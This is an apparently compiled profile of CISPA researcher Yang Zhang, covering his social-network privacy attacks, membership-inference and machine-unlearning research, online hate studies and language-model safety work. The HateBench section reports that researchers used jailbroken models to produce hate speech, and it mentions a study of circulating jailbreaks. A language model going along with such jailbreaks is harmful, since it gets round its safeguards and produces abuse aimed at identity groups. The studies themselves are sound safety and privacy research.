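# Yang Zhang of CISPA: from location and social-network privacy to machine-learning security

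## Studies in Shandong and Luxembourg, and the walk2friends attack (2005 to 2018)

Yang Zhang is a computer scientist and tenured faculty member at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a research centre in Saarbrücken, Germany. CISPA describes his field as trustworthy machine learning, meaning the privacy, safety and security of machine-learning models. Zhang writes on his homepage that he concentrates on large language models and also studies misinformation, hate speech and memes.

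Much of Zhang's work consists of inference attacks, which derive private information from data or model outputs that do not explicitly contain it. For example, a person may hide their list of friends on a social network but still post the gym, café and park they go to. In 2017, Zhang and three colleagues built walk2friends, an attack that uses such posts to work out who the person's friends are. Since about 2018 he has mostly targeted machine-learning models instead, with early papers on membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data).

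He is hard to look up because many researchers share his name. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as Yang Zhang 0016 and numbers his namesakes up to 0132. Three of the others also have an affiliation with Shandong University, where he studied, so his name and that affiliation together are not enough to identify a paper as his.

### From elliptic curves to social networks

Zhang was born in Shandong, China, in 1987. He earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering from Shandong University in 2009 and a master's in computer science there in 2012, according to Zhang's *CV* (2020). He was an exchange student at the University of Luxembourg from September 2010 to October 2011. He wrote the two earliest papers on his list, from 2011 and 2013, with Johann Großschädl. Both are about elliptic-curve cryptography on wireless sensors, which is low-level engineering and very different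 from his later work. This form of public-key cryptography uses short keys, so it suits sensors with 8-bit processors and very little memory.

In December 2012 he returned to Luxembourg for a doctorate under Sjouke Mauw and Jun Pang. Pang supervised him day to day and, by Zhang's account, led him into research on privacy in social networks. He defended his thesis on 22 November 2016.

Three of the five research chapters in Zhang's thesis, *To Share or not to Share* (2016), are about access control, the rules by which a user decides who may see a photo or a post, though he presents the whole thesis as research on users' privacy. In one chapter, he and Pang design a logical language for rules that the usual "friends only" setting cannot express, such as letting only colleagues who went to the same bar see the photos from that bar. Another gives cryptographic protocols for social networks with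 no central company, so that users can enforce a rule such as "at least k friends in common" without leaking private information.

The third is about blacklists. Suppose Alice lets friends of friends see a photo, and Charlie qualifies through Bob, but Bob has blacklisted Charlie. The system then needs a rule for whether Charlie can see the photo. Zhang, Pang and Marcos Cramer identified three separate yes-or-no decisions like this, which give eight possible policies, and wrote algorithms to enforce them. In *An Empirical Study on User Access Control in Online Social Networks* (2016), Ni, Zhang and colleagues tracked the settings of 150,000 Twitter users and 280,000 Instagram users in New York for three months.

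All this work protects privacy by giving people better control over who can access their information. The remaining two chapters predict where users go and who their friends are, and their focus on privacy seems to have come late. The work on location began as data mining, as did two of Zhang's other papers from the period, one on how weather affects movement in cities and one on whether the hashtag #like4like really brings more likes.

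### Predicting places from groups of friends

Pang and Zhang (2015), in *Location Prediction*, asked whether people's movements follow all their friends or only particular groups of them, such as family or colleagues. They used check-ins, which are records that a user was at a named place at a given time, usually shared on a social network. In this paper, a pair of coordinates replaced the place name. They took some of the check-ins from Gowalla, a location-sharing network of the time, and collected the rest from Twitter between December 2014 and April 2015. They studied New York and San Francisco and included only users with at least 100 check-ins in the city, which left roughly 400 people on Gowalla and 3,300 on Twitter.

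For each user, they took the network of the user's friends, leaving out the user, and split it into tightly connected communities with an algorithm called Infomap. The average user had about five communities. They then clustered each community's check-ins to find the areas where its members spend time. To predict whether the user would be at a certain place at a certain hour, they picked the community with an area nearest to that place. They gave a classifier the community's distance from the place, its size, how densely its members were connected, and information about the time of day and week.

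They measured the result by AUC, among other scores. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random true case above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the New York Twitter data, the predictor reached 0.83 using the user's nearest community, compared with 0.73 using the largest community and 0.71 using a random one. The nearest community also did better than all of the user's friends together, but worse than the user's own past check-ins. Adding the communities to those check-ins did not help.

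For every place a user had visited, Pang and Zhang drew one other place in the city at random, and the classifier had to tell the two apart. This is easier than locating a user, so an AUC of 0.83 does not show that the classifier could do so.

They mention privacy in a single sentence when they introduce the prediction task, after location recommendation and targeted advertising. A year later, the same study became chapter 6 of the thesis, under the title "Location Inference". The method, datasets and scores are the same, but the chapter adds a section on the adversary and calls the predictor an "inference attack". The same tool can recommend a restaurant or track a person, and Zhang had evidently begun to think about who else might use it.

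In Chapter 7, Zhang did the reverse and predicted friendships from places. He gave every place in New York and Los Angeles a score for how well it suits socialising. A place scored high if influential users visited it often, and users counted as influential if they visited high-scoring places and had influential friends. Webster Hall, a music venue, came top in New York, and a branch of Staples came last. A classifier using only the scores of the places two users had in common could tell friends from strangers with an AUC of 0.82. But it worked only on pairs with at least two places in common, and the attacker had to train it on other people's known friendships.

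### How walk2friends works

In January 2017 Zhang moved to Saarbrücken as a postdoctoral researcher with Michael Backes, who has co-authored much of his work since. Mathias Humbert, who had sat on Zhang's thesis committee, joined them, and Pang remained a co-author. *walk2friends* (Backes, Humbert and colleagues, 2017) removed both limits of the thesis chapter.

Friendships are a privacy concern because people hide them. The share of Facebook users in New York who concealed their friend lists rose from 17.2% in 2010 to 56.2% in 2011. In the slides for his conference talk, Zhang gave office romance as an example of a sensitive tie and pointed to the US National Security Agency's "co-traveler" programme, which searches location data for unknown associates of known targets. The attacker in the paper sees check-ins but no friendships, and could be a phone company, a card company, an app, or another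 user of the network.

The attack starts from a graph with users on one side and places on the other. A line joins each user to every place where they have checked in, weighted by the number of check-ins there. No lines join users to each other, because the attacker is trying to find out which users are connected.

Next come random walks on this graph, from a user to a place, from the place to another of its visitors, and so on. The program takes 20 walks of 100 steps from every user. At each step it picks the next node in proportion to the weights:

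$$P(\text{next}=y \mid \text{current}=x)=\frac{w_{x,y}}{\sum_{z} w_{x,z}}$$

Here $w_{x,y}$ is the number of check-ins on the line between $x$ and $y$, or zero if there is no line, and the sum runs over all neighbours $z$ of $x$.

An invented example shows how this connects two people who share no place. A has three check-ins at a gym and one at a café. C has one at the gym and one at a park. B has three at the park. Starting from A, the walk goes to the gym with probability 3/4. One of the gym's four check-ins is C's, so it moves on to C with probability 1/4. From C it goes to the park with probability 1/2, and from the park to B with probability 3/4. The walk A, gym, C, park, B therefore has probability

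$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{4}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{3}{4}=\tfrac{9}{128}\approx 7\%.$$

So about one walk in fourteen from A reaches B in four steps, and a walk of 100 steps has many more chances to get there. Popular places count for less. For example, if the gym were a railway station with a thousand check-ins, one of them C's, the probability of stepping from it to C would be one in a thousand.

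A small neural network called skip-gram then turns the walks into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers learned for an item so that similar items get similar lists. Researchers first used skip-gram on text, and here each walk plays the part of a sentence, with users and places as the words. Training adjusts the lists, 128 numbers long, so that the list for each node predicts the ten nodes before it and the ten after it. The probability that node $n$ appears near node $v$ is

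$$p(n \mid v)=\frac{e^{\theta(n)\cdot\theta(v)}}{\sum_{m} e^{\theta(m)\cdot\theta(v)}}$$

where $\theta(v)$ is the list for $v$ and the dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up. The sum runs over every user and place in the city, which is slow, so Backes and colleagues used a common shortcut: they trained the network to tell nodes that do appear near each other from sampled nodes that do not. Two users with similar surroundings in the walks end up with similar lists. In the example, A and B both keep turning up near C, the gym and the park.

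Finally the attacker compares the lists of two users by cosine similarity,

$$s(a,b)=\frac{\theta(a)\cdot\theta(b)}{\lVert\theta(a)\rVert\,\lVert\theta(b)\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction, and calls the pair friends if the value is above a threshold. Backes and colleagues suggest 0.86.

They call the attack unsupervised because the attacker needs no examples of known friendships. This is true of the similarity scores, but they chose the threshold, 0.86, from a curve that can't be drawn without knowing the real friendships. An attacker without that knowledge would have to guess the threshold.

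### Results on Instagram

The data were public Instagram check-ins from 2015 in three cities. Two users counted as friends if they followed each other, a rough but common proxy for friendship. Backes and colleagues removed likely celebrities and bots, and in most experiments kept only users with at least 20 check-ins.

| City | Users | Places | Check-ins | Friend pairs | Gain in AUC over best earlier method |
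|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 44,371 | 25,868 | 1,843,187 | 193,995 | 17% |
| Los Angeles | 30,679 | 22,260 | 1,301,991 | 129,004 | 20% |
| London | 13,187 | 10,693 | 500,776 | 25,413 | 13% |

The AUC was near 0.8. The gains of 13% to 20% over 14 measures from three earlier papers somewhat overstate the attack's advantage, because seven of those measures don't work for two people with no place in common, and Backes and colleagues used random guesses for such pairs. On pairs with at least one shared place, the lead over the best earlier measure shrinks to 9% in Los Angeles, 7% in London and 5% in New York.

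walk2friends was designed to handle pairs of users with no place in common, who made up more than half of all pairs and around 30% of pairs of friends. On these pairs it had an AUC of about 0.72 in New York and Los Angeles, while the best earlier measures were close to 0.5. For users with as few as five check-ins, the AUC was still near 0.75 in Los Angeles. Replacing exact places with grid squares about 50 metres wide made almost no difference to the attack's performance.

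### Three defences

Backes and colleagues tested three defences against the attack, and report the New York figures in most detail. Hiding deletes a random share of the check-ins. Replacement swaps the place in a check-in for another, using a random walk from the user to pick a plausible one. Generalisation makes every check-in less precise, so that the Museum of Modern Art becomes an art and entertainment place in a certain square kilometre.

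They treated an AUC below 0.7 as a poor prediction. Lowering the AUC that far required hiding 80% of the check-ins or replacing 50% of them. Replacement lowers it more for the same share of altered data because it puts false information into the network, while hiding check-ins only removes information.

It also does more damage to honest uses of the data. The paper scores usefulness from 0 to 1 by how closely the distribution of each user's check-ins across places matches the original. When usefulness had to be at least 0.6, hiding and replacement performed about equally, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.67. But with 90% of check-ins altered, replacement lowered the AUC to 0.54 and hiding lowered it to 0.59.

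Generalisation did badly, as even the mildest version cut usefulness to 0.57 and left the AUC at 0.77. The harshest lowered the AUC to 0.67 but left usefulness at 0.06. The attack still worked because an attacker can guess the original places by popularity. For example, a check-in at an art venue in midtown Manhattan is more likely to be at the Museum of Modern Art than at a small gallery nearby. Such guesses recovered 52% of the original places under the mildest version.

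None of this helps an individual much. Backes and colleagues altered the whole dataset at once, which a platform could do before sharing it. They did not test what happens when only one user hides check-ins.

### How many of the flagged pairs are friends?

Almost all pairs of people in a city are strangers. In the New York data, fewer than 0.02% of pairs were friends. (The paper gives the number of pairs as more than 9.8 billion, but 44,371 users make about 0.98 billion pairs, which also fits the percentage.) Backes and colleagues therefore evaluated the attack on equal numbers of friend and stranger pairs, and they chose AUC because it does not depend on the ratio of friends to strangers. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it gives little indication of how often the attacker would be right.

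The paper gives enough information to work that out for Los Angeles, although the calculation that follows is not in it. With the threshold at 0.86, the true positive rate was 0.8, so the attack identified 80% of friends. The false positive rate, the share of strangers whom the attack wrongly marked as friends, was 0.34.

The 30,679 users make about 470.6 million pairs, of which 129,004 are friends. The attack would flag about 103,000 of the friend pairs and 34% of the stranger pairs, or about 160 million. Only about 1 in 1,550 flagged pairs would therefore be friends. In the balanced test, the same threshold is right about 70% of the time.

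The average user in Los Angeles has about eight friends in the data. If the intelligence agency used the attack on one known target with that many friends, it would get a list of some 10,400 names, including about seven of the friends. For the list to include 80% of friends and be half correct, the false positive rate would have to be around 0.02%, some 1,500 times lower than it was. A stricter threshold would shorten the list but miss more friends, and an AUC of 0.8 doesn't measure how well the attack works at such a threshold.

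The attack looks more dangerous when used by somebody who already has a suspicion. A flag multiplies the odds of friendship by 0.8/0.34, or about 2.4, so an employer who saw a one in ten chance that two people were close would now see about one in five. Even this probably overstates the evidence a flag would give of an office romance. The false positive rate comes from strangers drawn at random across the city, whereas colleagues go to the same building and lunch places whether or not they like each other, so more of them would presumably be flagged by mistake.

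walk2friends shows that check-ins leak information about friendships, including those between people who never check in at the same place. But the attack would be close to useless on its own for picking friends out of a whole city.

### Tagvisor

A year later Zhang, Humbert and colleagues (2018), in *Tagvisor*, showed that an attacker could identify the exact location of an Instagram post from its hashtags alone. Accuracy was 70% among 498 places in New York, and 76% in Los Angeles and London, where there were fewer places. For users whose earlier posts the attacker had not seen, accuracy was still 56% to 62%. They also proposed a program that suggests changes to revealing hashtags before the user posts them. Changing two hashtags was enough for a near-optimal balance between privacy and meaning.

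## From group leader to faculty: privacy attacks on machine-learning models (2019 to 2022)

Zhang became a research group leader at CISPA in January 2019 and joined its faculty, on the tenure track, in February 2020. CISPA had started as a centre at Saarland University and became a separate research centre within the Helmholtz Association, which groups Germany's large national research centres. Zhang's CV of June 2020 reflects this change, listing his employer as "CISPA, Saarland University" until December 2018 and as the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security from January 2019.

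### From patients to training data

Much of Zhang's work in these years is about determining whether a particular record is in a model's training data. Researchers had already asked the same question about patients in medical studies, which may publish only averages, such as how common each genetic variant is among participants. In *ML-Leaks*, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trace the idea back to Homer and colleagues, who compared a person's DNA with such averages to work out whether the person had taken part. If all participants have the same disease, knowing that someone took part also reveals their diagnosis.

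Backes, Humbert and Pascal Berrang extended the attack to other biomedical data in 2016, the year before Zhang joined them in Saarbrücken. With them and others, he wrote a paper on privacy risks in biomedical data in 2018 and one on MBeacon in 2019. A beacon is a service that answers yes-or-no questions about the contents of a medical database. MBeacon is a version for DNA methylation data (chemical marks on DNA) that makes it harder to find out whether a particular patient is in the database.

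MBeacon and ML-Leaks both appeared in the same session of the 2019 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). MBeacon won the best paper award that CISPA's profile of Zhang mentions without naming the paper. The NDSS award list includes it as one of four distinguished papers. Zhang's CV gives this as 4 of 521, which matches the number of submissions reported in the Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2019 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2019). The symposium accepted 89 of them.

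### How membership inference works

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) carried out the first such attack on machine-learning models. Their targets included models trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of their datasets contained hospital discharge records.

The targets are classifiers, which take a record and return a probability for each class. The attacker can send in records and read the probabilities, but cannot look inside the model. Many classifiers overfit, which means they classify their training records more accurately than new ones. An overfit classifier tends to give one class a very high probability when it sees a training record, and to spread the probabilities more evenly for other records.

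To learn this difference, the attacker trains a shadow model, which imitates the target. The attacker splits a dataset in half, trains the shadow model on one half, and collects its outputs for both halves. Since the attacker knows which records the shadow model was trained on, these outputs can serve as labelled examples for training another classifier, the attack model, to tell training records from other records. The attacker then applies the attack model to the target's outputs.

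Shokri and colleagues assumed that the attacker could train several shadow models with the same structure as the target and, in most experiments, had data from the same distribution as the target's training data. Salem and colleagues dropped these assumptions one by one.

| Attack | Shadow models | Needs the target's structure | Needs data like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shokri and colleagues | several | yes | yes |
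| ML-Leaks, single shadow model | one | no | yes |
| ML-Leaks, borrowed data | one | no | no |
| ML-Leaks, no shadow model | none | no | no |

### What ML-Leaks found

Salem and colleagues used eight datasets, including photos, faces, newsgroup posts, shopping records and location check-ins. Half the records in each test were training records, so guessing would give a precision of 0.5. (Precision is the share of flagged records that really were in the training data, and recall is the share of training records that the attack flags.)

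With a single shadow model, the attack reached a precision and recall of 0.95 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes. The earlier method scored 0.95 and 0.94 with ten shadow models and 100 attack models. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of classifier the target is can train several kinds on the same data and pool their outputs. With this approach, precision fell from 1.0 to 0.94 against a random forest and did not fall against two other kinds of classifier.

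The borrowed-data attack trains the shadow model on an unrelated dataset. A shadow model trained on newsgroup posts gave a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.93 against the CIFAR-100 photo classifier. This can work because the attack model gets only the three highest probabilities, which can look much the same for photos as for text. The attack did not work between every pair of datasets, but Shokri and colleagues' method for handling missing data also had limits. It built synthetic records, each of which took 156 queries to the target, and it worked only for yes-or-no features.

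Without a shadow model, the attacker calls a record a training record if the target model's highest output probability for it is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, Salem and colleagues fed the target random inputs, such as images of noise, and took a value that only about 10% of the resulting highest probabilities exceeded. On several datasets, the highest probability separated training records from others with an AUC above 0.8.

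These results depend heavily on overfitting. The CIFAR-100 target classified only about 22% of new photos correctly, 78 percentage points below its accuracy on its training photos. The paper's most impressive results therefore come from a classifier too inaccurate to be useful. On census records, where the gap was 2 points, the attack was no better than guessing. But it also worked on a model that Google's service had built from shopping records, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.89.

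Both of the paper's defences reduce overfitting. Dropout randomly removes half the connections in a neural network at each training step. On CIFAR-100 it lowered the attack's precision from 0.95 to 0.61 and the classifier's accuracy only from 0.22 to 0.21, and on some datasets accuracy rose. It did not help on the newsgroup posts. Model stacking trains two models and then a third on their outputs, using separate data for each, so no record directly influences more than one of them. It works for any type of classifier and helped on the newsgroup posts, but it reduced accuracy more than dropout did on the shopping data.

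Zhang also co-authored MemGuard (2019), a defence that disguises a model's output probabilities. It fails against attackers who use only the predicted class, and Zheng Li and Zhang published such an attack in 2021. These attacks gradually alter a record until the predicted class changes, which usually takes a larger alteration if the record was in the training data.

### Why a deletion can expose a record

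The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their data erased. This raises the problem of machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. The simplest method is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen et al., 2020), with Yang Zhang as last author, found that machine unlearning, the removal of a person's data from a trained model, can expose the person who asked for the deletion. The paper appeared in 2021 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS).

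For example, suppose a hospital has a model that predicts whether a patient has a certain illness, and Anna's record is in the training data. The model's confidence in its prediction for her is 0.95. She asks the hospital to delete her record, and after the hospital retrains the model without it, the confidence falls to 0.60. Ben's record was never in the training data, and the confidence for him is 0.61 before the retraining and 0.62 after.

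An attacker who looks only at the new model cannot tell Anna from Ben. Her 0.95 in the old model is a hint, but some easy records that were never in the training data get 0.95 too. Somebody who has saved the old answers can compare the two models, for example by the distance between their outputs:

$$d(x)=\lVert P_o(x)-P_u(x)\rVert_2$$

Here $P_o(x)$ is the original model's list of probabilities for record $x$, and $P_u(x)$ is the unlearned model's list. With two classes, Anna's list goes from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.60, 0.40), a distance of about 0.49. Ben's distance is about 0.01. The new model contains no trace of Anna. The leak comes from comparing the two models' outputs, so a more thorough deletion would not prevent it.

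### Training the attack, and its results

The attacker simulates deletions on shadow models. In the standard set-up, Chen and colleagues trained 20 shadow models on 5,000 records each, then retrained each one 100 times, leaving out one record each time. They trained the attack model on the outputs before and after each deletion, using the deleted records as positive examples and an equal number of records that neither model had been trained on as negative examples. Five original shadow models worked about as well as 20, and the number of retrained models hardly mattered, so an attacker could train far fewer models.

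They also tried several ways of presenting the two lists of probabilities to the attack model. Giving it both lists in full worked best against overfitted targets, while giving it the differences between them worked better against targets that did about equally well on training records and new ones. Sorting the probabilities first helped in both cases.

The table gives the AUC for some of the targets, beside that of ordinary membership inference on the original model alone.

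| Data | Target model | Comparing two models | Ordinary membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, New York | logistic regression | 0.983 | 0.490 |
| Traffic accidents | decision tree | 0.929 | 0.501 |
| Census records | decision tree | 0.882 | 0.497 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | DenseNet | 0.881 | 0.630 |
| CIFAR-10 photos | ResNet50 | 0.719 | 0.548 |
| Handwritten digits | small neural network | 0.511 | 0.496 |
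| Census records | small neural network | 0.506 | 0.503 |

Avoiding overfitting protected models in ML-Leaks, but it is not enough here. The decision tree for census records was only 2 points more accurate on its training data than on other data. Ordinary membership inference failed on it completely, yet the comparison worked well. Chen and colleagues think trees are especially exposed because removing one record can change their branches.

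They write that their attack consistently beats ordinary membership inference. This is numerically true, but in the last two rows the advantage is too small to help an attacker.

### When the attack weakens

The comparison is clearest when the two models differ by one record. When the owner of the logistic regression model deleted ten of its 5,000 records at once, the AUC fell from 0.972 to 0.842. The AUC fell similarly when the attacker missed some versions between the two they had saved.

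Chen and colleagues consider ten in 5,000, or 0.2%, a high share for deletion requests. But an owner with a million records could collect 2,000 requests before reaching that share, and has good reason to wait because retraining takes a lot of computation. Removing one record from a million also presumably changes a model much less than removing one from 5,000. The results are therefore a better guide to small models that their owners retrain often.

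The attack was also less effective against SISA, an unlearning method that requires less computation than retraining the whole model. SISA splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and averages their predictions. To delete a record, the owner retrains only the model for that part, and averaging makes the resulting change in the combined prediction smaller.

Chen and colleagues tested four defences. Against the logistic regression model, one version of the attack had an AUC of 0.969 with no defence.

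- Publishing only the highest probability left it at 0.948.
- Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme, lowered it to 0.610.
- Publishing only the predicted class lowered it to 0.546. They warn that an attacker may be able to recover much of the hidden probabilities through repeated queries.
- Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any single record, lowered it to 0.519 at a loose setting and 0.500 at a strict one.

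Differential privacy gives the strongest protection but makes the model less accurate, and *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) still gives this cost as its drawback.

### Social graphs and duplicate records

SISA works poorly when the records are people in a social network, because graph neural networks classify each person partly by their connections, and splitting the network at random cuts many of these. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed GraphEraser in *Graph Unlearning*. It keeps closely connected groups together by using community detection, which Zhang had used in his thesis to predict where people go, to choose which records share a model. On one dataset, ordinary community detection gave groups of between 2 and 113 members. Retraining only the affected model saves little time when the deleted person belongs to a large group, so GraphEraser also limits group size.

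Deletion was 2 to 36 times faster than full retraining, with the greatest speedup on the largest dataset. On Cora, a standard test graph, one type of network had an F1 score (where 1 is perfect) of 0.676 with GraphEraser, 0.509 with random splitting and 0.739 with full retraining. Chen and colleagues recommend random splitting for data where connections contribute little to the predictions, because it was usually good enough there. A competing paper, *Inductive Graph Unlearning* (2023), tested GraphEraser on networks that must handle people who were not in the training graph. On Cora, one such network had an accuracy of 93% after full retraining, at most 54% with GraphEraser and 72% with the paper's own method.

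In *Data Duplication* (2025), Ye, Zhu and colleagues, with Zhang as last author, considered an attacker who plants copies of somebody else's records in the training data and then asks for the copies to be deleted. The model's owner retrains from scratch, but the originals are still there, so the model behaves as if it had trained on the deleted data, and the attacker can accuse the owner of cheating. To get past software that removes duplicates, the attacker can make the copies look different while keeping nearly the same effect on the model. Ye and colleagues describe this as a failure of retraining, the gold standard of unlearning. It seems fairer to say that retraining removed exactly the records in the deletion request, but the request left out the originals.

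### The false-positive objection

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should report how many training records an attack finds at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Average measures such as accuracy, which researchers had been using, do not show whether an attack can identify even one training record with confidence. AUC has the same weakness, as the base rates for walk2friends showed. Most earlier attacks did badly when tested at such low false positive rates.

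Their own attack, LiRA, was ten times as powerful at low false positive rates. It works from the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's prediction for a record is. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the record in question and some without it, and computes

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p(\ell(x)\mid x\text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell(x)\mid x\text{ not in the training data})}$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the target's loss on record $x$. A high ratio means that the loss is more typical of models trained with the record. This corrects for the fact that some records are easy for any model.

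Zhang's group agreed in *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) that existing attacks raised too many false alarms, because most records outside the training data also have a small loss. Their attack uses how the loss changes during training. An outside record with a small final loss is usually easy to classify, so its loss is low early on, whereas the loss on a training record tends to fall gradually.

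The attacker cannot watch the target model being trained, so Liu and colleagues had the attacker train a copy on the target's outputs, a technique called distillation. The attacker saves the copy after each pass through the data and measures a record's loss on every saved version. The attacker can use the same copy to test every record, whereas LiRA needs many shadow models.

On CINIC-10, another set of photos, the attack found 5.3% of training records at a false positive rate of 0.1%, at least six times as many as any method in the comparison. If half the candidates are training records, about 98% of the records it flags are correctly identified, but this drops to about 5% if only one candidate in a thousand is a training record. The target models were again heavily overfitted, with an accuracy of at least 90% on training photos and at most 66% on new ones.

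The loss-trajectory attack has since become a standard baseline, for instance in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025). But *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes LiRA as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models.

### Language models

That condition is hard to meet for language models. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), measuring attacks at low false positive rates in the standard way is often impractical because it would require training too many models. Attacks that need less computation and use one threshold for every text can often recognise text that was not in the training data, but they confuse easy text from outside it with difficult text that was in it. The ML-Leaks attack without a shadow model also uses one threshold for every record,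 so its scores on the small classifiers of 2018 are weak evidence of how well it would work on language models.

Privacy leaks from unlearning are now a research field, reviewed in *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024). Chen and colleagues had found that comparing the two models revealed little about the records that stayed in the training data, with an AUC below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports a substantially larger leak for such records, but only for image classifiers, and leaves language models to future work. Retraining a large language model for each deletion would be far too expensive, so an attacker would more likely face two versions that differ by many records, or an approximate method of unlearning. The results for deleting records in groups suggest that a single person's record would then be harder to pick out, but the experiments used small classifiers, so this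 remains uncertain for large language models.

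## Tenure and the turn to language-model safety (2023 to 2026)

Zhang received tenure in May 2023, a little over three years after joining CISPA's faculty. In his CV of January 2026, he describes the post as "equivalent to full professor". His work now centres on large language models, and he puts safety ahead of privacy and security when describing it.

The subject of his papers changed quickly between 2022 and 2025. None of his 17 conference papers from 2022 has a language model in its title, although one is about toxic chatbots. In 2025, 12 of 27 do. The number of papers with "membership" in the title fell from four to two over the same period.

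Zhang's CV lists an honourable mention for best paper at CCS 2022, where he had seven papers, and a 2025 award for the best machine learning and security paper in cybersecurity. Neither the CV nor CISPA's profile names either paper. His homepage lists DE-FAKE as a finalist for best paper at CSAW Europe 2024, a cybersecurity event. DE-FAKE detects images made by text-to-image models and attributes each image to the model that made it.

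### From anti-Chinese abuse to unsafe images

Zhang was studying harmful content well before he turned to language models. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Tahmasbi, Schild and colleagues (2020), including Zhang, measured abuse of Chinese people on Twitter and on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They collected 222 million English tweets and 16.8 million /pol/ posts made between 28 October 2019 and 22 March 2020. The paper, *Go eat a bat, Chang!*, appeared at the Web Conference in 2021.

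Use of the eight slurs they counted peaked around 23 January, when China locked down Wuhan, and again around 16 March, when Donald Trump wrote of the "Chinese Virus". At the peaks, a single slur appeared in more than 1% of all /pol/ posts. The most common slur on Twitter, which merges "China" with "Nazi", barely appeared on /pol/, so a word list made for one site would miss much of the abuse on the other.

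Tahmasbi and colleagues searched for slurs they did not already know using skip-gram, the kind of network that walk2friends used to turn walks into embeddings. They trained a separate model on each week's posts and looked for words whose embeddings had moved close to "chinese" or "virus". They found "kungflu", for example, which emerged on /pol/ after January 2020. In later posts, Twitter users increasingly blamed China for the pandemic, while /pol/ users used more slurs and newer ones.

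The paper concludes that the pandemic drove the rise in abuse. The timing fits, but five months of data provide little evidence about earlier abuse. *On Xing Tian and the Perseverance of Anti-China Sentiment Online* (2022), a follow-up by Zhang's group and others, covered Reddit and /pol/ from 2016 to 2021. It found that the abuse was well established before COVID-19, and that political events had mostly sustained it. The pandemic greatly increased it and changed its character.

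The hateful part of a meme may be the picture, so counting words does not work. In 2023 Yiting Qu, Zhang and colleagues studied how hateful memes evolve, using contrastive learning, which trains a model to give matching pictures and texts similar embeddings. Later that year, in *Unsafe Diffusion*, they studied the hateful memes that a text-to-image model can produce. The group's *UnsafeBench* (2024) compares image safety classifiers on real and AI-generated pictures, and *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) covers the risks of a newer kind of image generator.

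### HateBench

Companies use hate speech detectors to clean training data and to check what their language models write. These detectors were trained mostly on human-written text, so it was unclear how well they would work on text from a model. Zhang's group presented a test for this, *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), at the USENIX Security Symposium.

They asked six language models to write about 34 identity groups, such as religions, nationalities and sexual orientations. Half the requests were negative and half positive or neutral. Since most models refuse to write hate speech, they also used jailbroken versions. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model give output its safeguards are meant to block. (Zhang and colleagues had earlier characterised and evaluated jailbreaks already in circulation, in *Do Anything Now*, which appeared at CCS in 2024.)

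Two authors labelled each of the 11,016 samples, and a third settled disagreements. Removing refusals left 3,641 hateful samples and 4,197 harmless ones. About 91% of the hateful samples came from jailbroken models.

Shen and colleagues tested eight detectors, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation. The table gives each detector's F1 score, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

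| Detector | All models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
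| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

Every detector did worse on text from GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5, though TweetHate's performance hardly changed. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors have trouble detecting hate speech from newer models and need continual updating.

For Perspective, at least, their results suggest that the newer GPT-4 led to more false alarms, not more missed hate speech. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless samples but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. The paper does not calculate how much of the hate speech it caught, but these figures, the F1 scores and the number of samples of each kind give about 94% for GPT-3.5 and 98% for GPT-4. Fewer than half of the GPT-4 samples it flagged were hateful.

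The likely cause is swearing. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless samples, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, often to emphasize praise. A platform relying on Perspective would therefore have removed a lot of rude but friendly text.

The evidence for a decline over time is also weak, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models tested from the same series. OpenAI has since replaced both. Seven of the eight detectors still did better on GPT-4's text than on text written by people. The detectors' performance also varied across groups. Perspective's F1 score on model-written text ranged from 0.667 for gay people to 0.933 for Christians.

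### SaLoRA: fine-tuning without losing safety training

A detector catches harmful text after a model has written it. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but customers often fine-tune a model by training it further on their own data, and this can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) investigated why this happens and proposed a remedy.

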